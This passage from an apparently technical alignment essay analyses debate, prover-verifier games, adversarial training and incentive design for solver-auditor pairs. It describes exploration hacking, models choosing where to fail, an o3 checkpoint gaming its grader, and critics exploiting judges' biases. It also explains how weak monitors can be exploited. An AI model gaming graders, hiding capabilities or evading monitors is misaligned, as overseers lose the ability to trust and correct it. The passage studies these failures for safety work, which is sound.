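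In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two models argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. In prover-verifier training, a prover writes solutions and a weaker verifier learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that convince the verifier and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect solutions that convince it. Adversarial training is similar. An attacker searches for cases that a reward model or monitor gets wrong, and developers train the model on those cases.

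The safety argument in each case is about equilibrium. If a model gains nothing by being dishonest against an opponent that plays well, two models that both play well should end up honest. Much less is known about models that play only fairly well.

### The gain from deviating

Let $x$ be the rules and rewards of a contest, and $V_x(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ the return of player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum contest, player 2 receives $-V_x$. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$:

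$$V_x(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ge V_x(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_x(\pi_1,\pi_2)\le V_x(\pi_1,\pi_2')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }\pi_1',\pi_2'.$$

The Nikaido-Isoda function, named after two mathematicians who introduced it in 1955, adds up what the two players could still gain. The current return cancels, which leaves

$$\psi(x,\pi)=\max_{\pi_1'}V_x(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}V_x(\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

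It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If $\psi\le\varepsilon$, the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and every ε-Nash equilibrium has $\psi\le2\varepsilon$.

Suppose a model puts an error in one of two files and a monitor has time to check only one. The model chooses the first file with probability $h$, the monitor checks it with probability $c$, and $V$ is the probability that the monitor misses the error. Then

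$$\psi=|h-\tfrac12|+|c-\tfrac12| ,$$

and both players choose at random in equilibrium. Now let the monitor always check the first file while the model still chooses at random. The monitor misses half the errors, just as it would in equilibrium. But $\psi$ is 0.5, because a model that learned the monitor's habit could get every error past it. A monitor's success rate against its current opponent can therefore say very little about how it would do against a better one.

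Shen and colleagues use $\psi$ as a penalty for a designer who sets the incentives of two competing players. The designer minimises $f+\lambda\psi$, where $\psi$, the players' combined gains, replaces the inner gap in the single-agent value penalty. They state that if $\lambda\ge1/\delta$, every local or global solution of this penalised problem also solves the relaxed problem for some tolerance on $\psi$ of at most $\delta$. The printed condition omits constants that it needs, because multiplying $f$ by 1,000 requires a $\lambda$ 1,000 times larger. The single-agent argument for local solutions also applies here and gives the same bound, with $\psi$ in place of the inner gap.

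The result also needs a regulariser. In the file example, $\psi$ has a kink at the equilibrium. When the monitor checks at random, both files are equally good for the model, so it has no unique best reply. With a bonus for randomness as the regulariser, each player has a single best reply to any opponent and $\psi$ is differentiable, though the bonus can also shift the equilibrium.

To compute the gradient of $\psi$, the algorithm trains a best reply to each player while holding the other fixed. If a reply is undertrained, the estimate of $\psi$ is too low, just as the estimate of the inner gap is too low when the reference policy is undertrained. Two policies with exploitable habits can then appear to be in equilibrium because the trained replies are too weak to exploit them.

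### A weak attacker in image classification

This failure is well documented in image classification. A small change to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training makes the classifier robust by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le r}\text{loss}(\theta,\,\text{image}+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $r$ limits the change $\delta_i$ to each pixel. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change. A single-step attack computes the slope of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full amount $r$ in the direction that raises the loss. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time.

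Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the accuracy of their larger network.

| Attack used in training | No attack | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
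| Multi-step | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The classifier trained on single-step attacks looked almost perfectly robust to them but had no robustness to the stronger search. It was also more accurate on images altered by the single-step attack than on clean ones, a sign that this attack was no longer finding damaging changes.

A single step finds the worst change only if the loss is linear. Suppose an attacker can brighten one pixel by $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $4\delta(1-\delta)$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is 4, so the single-step attack moves all the way to $\delta=1$, where the loss is zero. The worst change is $\delta=0.5$, with a loss of 1. Training can therefore lower the classifier's loss by making the loss curve enough that the attack overshoots, and gradient descent will find that solution if it is easier to reach than robustness.

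In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that training against a single-step attack can work if the attack starts from a random point. After six minutes of training, their classifier was about 45% accurate against multi-step attacks. But in some runs this accuracy suddenly collapsed to nearly zero, while accuracy against the training attack stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting, and stopped training when accuracy against a multi-step attack dropped on a small batch of images. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse when the attack can make larger changes to the image. Their remedy penalises the classifier if the slope of the loss changes direction within the permitted range, which keeps the single-step attack accurate. In *Make Some Noise*,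 de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) got similar protection about three times faster by adding more random noise before the step.

A verifier or monitor that trains against a weak opponent runs the same risk. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that only some versions of the game have the desired equilibria, and that the order of moves matters. If the verifier commits first, its rule has to withstand the most persuasive prover, and the guarantee doesn't apply if training never produces that prover. For images, a multi-step attack that takes little compute exposes the problem, but developers have no comparably reliable search over everything a language model might write.

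### What the debate theorems assume

The first theorems about debate assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Under those assumptions, a judge limited to polynomial time could use debate with cross-examination to settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs take exponentially long to check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still unclear whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited.

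A known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false, but finding out which one means factoring the number, which may be infeasible. If the rules require the honest debater to point to the flaw, the dishonest one wins.

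One earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, makes the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. This gives up much of the advantage of debate, which is that the judge examines only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, makes the argument, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities:

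1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if they imply an error in Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.
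4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

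But Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with $\rho=4$. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has $\rho=10$, because the errors can add up. The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which honest provers can find only unstable arguments, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover.

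The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities where the proof needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

### When debate training stops early

With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can guarantee an average payoff of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on questions where Alice knows the answers and the argument is stable. Against any prover strategy, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold Alice's average payoff to

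$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta ,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires more computation from Bob.

Comparing these payoffs shows what happens near equilibrium. Suppose each player is within $\alpha$ of its best play, with Alice committing to a strategy first. Let $\gamma$ be the share of questions on which Alice lacks the answers, and also the share on which the argument is unstable. Then, roughly,

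$$\Pr(\text{Alice is wrong})\;\le\;\rho^{\,d+1}\,(2\alpha+\eta+2\gamma).$$

Setting $\eta$ and $\gamma$ to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and $\alpha$ just below that value, gives the paper's result that Alice is right on more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions. This is the margin rule from the discussion of outer constraints, with $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ as the margin. The table shows how small the margin becomes when more than 95% of answers must be correct.

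| Stability $\rho$ | Levels $d$ | Honest payoff guaranteed | Permitted distance from best play $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the last rows require very high accuracy. With $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, a distance of 0.0001 from best play allows wrong answers on about 80% of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. If payoffs from single debates had a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring that average to within 0.000002 would take more than two billion debates. Real debaters could do much better than these worst-case bounds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will.

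A flat training curve doesn't establish that the players are near a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues treat being near equilibrium as a separate claim that a developer has to defend. They are most worried about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They say there is no way to rule this out, which they call a major gap. One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward stays about the same, Alice probably had no large weakness. This test estimates one of the two gains in the Nikaido-Isoda function, with the usual limitation that a weak Bob won't find Alice's weaknesses.

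Even at equilibrium, a debate would protect only what it rewards. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debate can still disclose information that the designer wanted to keep private. A limit on disclosure is an outer constraint, and a judge who scores only correctness doesn't enforce it.

### Where the remaining failures fall

Even a successful proof usually allows some failures. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team expects guarantees based on learning theory to ensure success in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. Standard theory treats the remaining cases as random draws from the data, but the team warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to fail.

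Errors that an agent chooses can be far more dangerous than independent errors at the same rate. Suppose a research agent takes 10,000 actions in a work period and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 10 on average. Suppose also that serious harm requires five particular actions to go wrong together. If errors are independent, the chance of this is $0.001^5=10^{-15}$. An agent that could choose its errors could cause the harm with five, half its average number.

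Buhl and colleagues accept this worst case and assume that every error does as much damage as possible. They then try to show that causing an unacceptable outcome takes more bad actions than the error rate allows. They also isolate the work periods from one another so that errors can't accumulate. But the error rate limits only the average number of errors per period, much as an average cost limit applies across training runs. If harm requires 20 bad actions and the allowance is 10, the agent could still make 20 errors in half of the periods and none in the rest. Reducing that share to 1% requires an error rate of 0.002%.

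A bound on the average error allows a model to fail on every question of a rare type, even if it isn't strategic. A strategic model would also tend to fail where failure does more harm. To do that, it would have to recognise the cases that matter, behave differently on them, and keep doing so despite training. The theorem permits this, but that isn't evidence that current models do it. The o3 checkpoint in the previous section kept or broke promises depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, which meets one of these conditions in a simple setting.

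Buhl and colleagues also suggest that human judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, so the errors that survive may be mostly harmless. This seems plausible for blatant harm, but less so for a subtly misleading research result.

If designers can identify the dangerous questions, they can give them more weight. If such questions make up 10% of the training data instead of 0.1%, an overall error rate of 0.1% allows an error rate of at most 1% among them. Repeated checking helps only if the checks fail independently. If five debates each have a 1% chance of passing a false research paper and fail independently, all five pass it with probability $10^{-10}$. But a flaw that reliably misleads the judge passes every time. Buhl and colleagues propose repeated debates for final papers, but acknowledge that they would not catch such a flaw. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists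 as an open problem how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

### Experiments with trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters through self-play. The debates were about stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Two experiments from 2026 improved debate without training the debaters. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould and colleagues generated many candidate arguments and kept the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate produces better reward labels if the critic is better than the unaided judge and the judge can use the critic's argument. A single independent critique provided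 most of the benefit.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran full reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems, with an AI judge supplying the reward (RLAIF). A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions, and a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. In the debate version, the first model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

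| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider its stability more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at recognising correct solutions. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. In most real uses nobody has the correct answers, so a developer couldn't tell when to stop training with the judge alone.

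Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and some did worse. As in the single-step attack, once the policy has learned to get past a fixed opponent, that opponent's approval means little. A stronger critic wasn't always better. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but cut short some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them.

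Debate can fail because a weak critic leaves the policy far from equilibrium, or because a flawed judge makes the equilibrium itself dishonest. In the second case, better optimisation makes matters worse. In another test, a critic trained with the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. More training of the debaters may not remove that limit. A weaker judge also reduced debate's accuracy, though an extra turn for rebuttal nearly restored it.

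To see whether training had settled, the researchers matched solvers and critics from nearby points in the run. Neither side improved consistently after about 40% of training, and they found no clear cycling. This is a reasonable check for convergence, but it compares each player only with opponents from the same run. Training a new critic against the frozen solver would come closer to finding a best reply. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model had mastered before training.

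### Designing the equilibrium

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a solver that produces an answer and an auditor that decides whether to check it. The outer optimisation sets both players' rewards. They compare this to Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, where offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

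In the simplest version, the solver gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving and loses $P$ if the auditor checks. The auditor pays $k$ for each check, earns $c$ for catching misbehaviour, and pays $w$ for a false alarm. When $\Omega$ is positive but smaller than $P$, and $c$ exceeds $k$, the only equilibrium has

$$\Pr(\text{good behaviour})=\frac{c-k}{c+w},\qquad \Pr(\text{check})=\frac{\Omega}{P}.$$

Suppose $c=1$, $k=0.1$, $w=0.5$, $\Omega=0.2$ and $P=1$. The solver behaves well 60% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the punishment doesn't change the solver's behaviour, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. To make the solver behave well 95% of the time, the designer has to change the auditor's incentives, for example by cutting the cost of a check to 0.02 and the cost of a false alarm to 0.03.

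The players generally don't converge to this equilibrium. When the solver behaves well more than 60% of the time, checking stops being worthwhile. The auditor then checks less, misbehaviour becomes profitable, and the solver misbehaves more often. The outcome the designer most wants, good behaviour with no checks, isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards to hold the players near it.

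They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model in both roles. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results on held-out problems. The share of all samples that were incorrect solutions, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards or no auditor, it ended at about 60%. For the same amount of computation, changing the rewards less often worked better, as one would expect if the controller needs information about how the players respond to each set of rewards.

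The evidence comes from only one training run per method. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the hallucination rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a fixed reward. But the model declined to answer much more often, solved fewer problems overall, and scored lower on the designer's measure of value.

A post by one of the researchers, *Alignment as equilibrium design*, presents the broader proposal, which is to choose rewards, audits and penalties so that aligned behaviour is the stable equilibrium. It assumes that the models don't collude and, at first, that an expensive procedure such as debate settles disputes correctly. (The post gives the main reduction in hallucinations as 32%, but the paper's figures give 52%. The 32% is the paper's result on the second benchmark.)

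One commenter objected that many alignment methods already work when a trusted procedure can check answers, and that the hard problem is getting good behaviour where nobody can check. The coding experiments don't address this, since they used real tests to decide which solutions were correct. The author replied that incentives between models provide a training signal that developers haven't yet used, and that the approach doesn't rule out other methods.

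The commenter also suggested holding the rewards constant once the solver performs well and continuing to train, to see whether its performance declines. If it does, the controller is keeping the models at a point that training would otherwise move them away from. Developers could still deploy the solver from that point, but they would need to keep the controller running during any later training.
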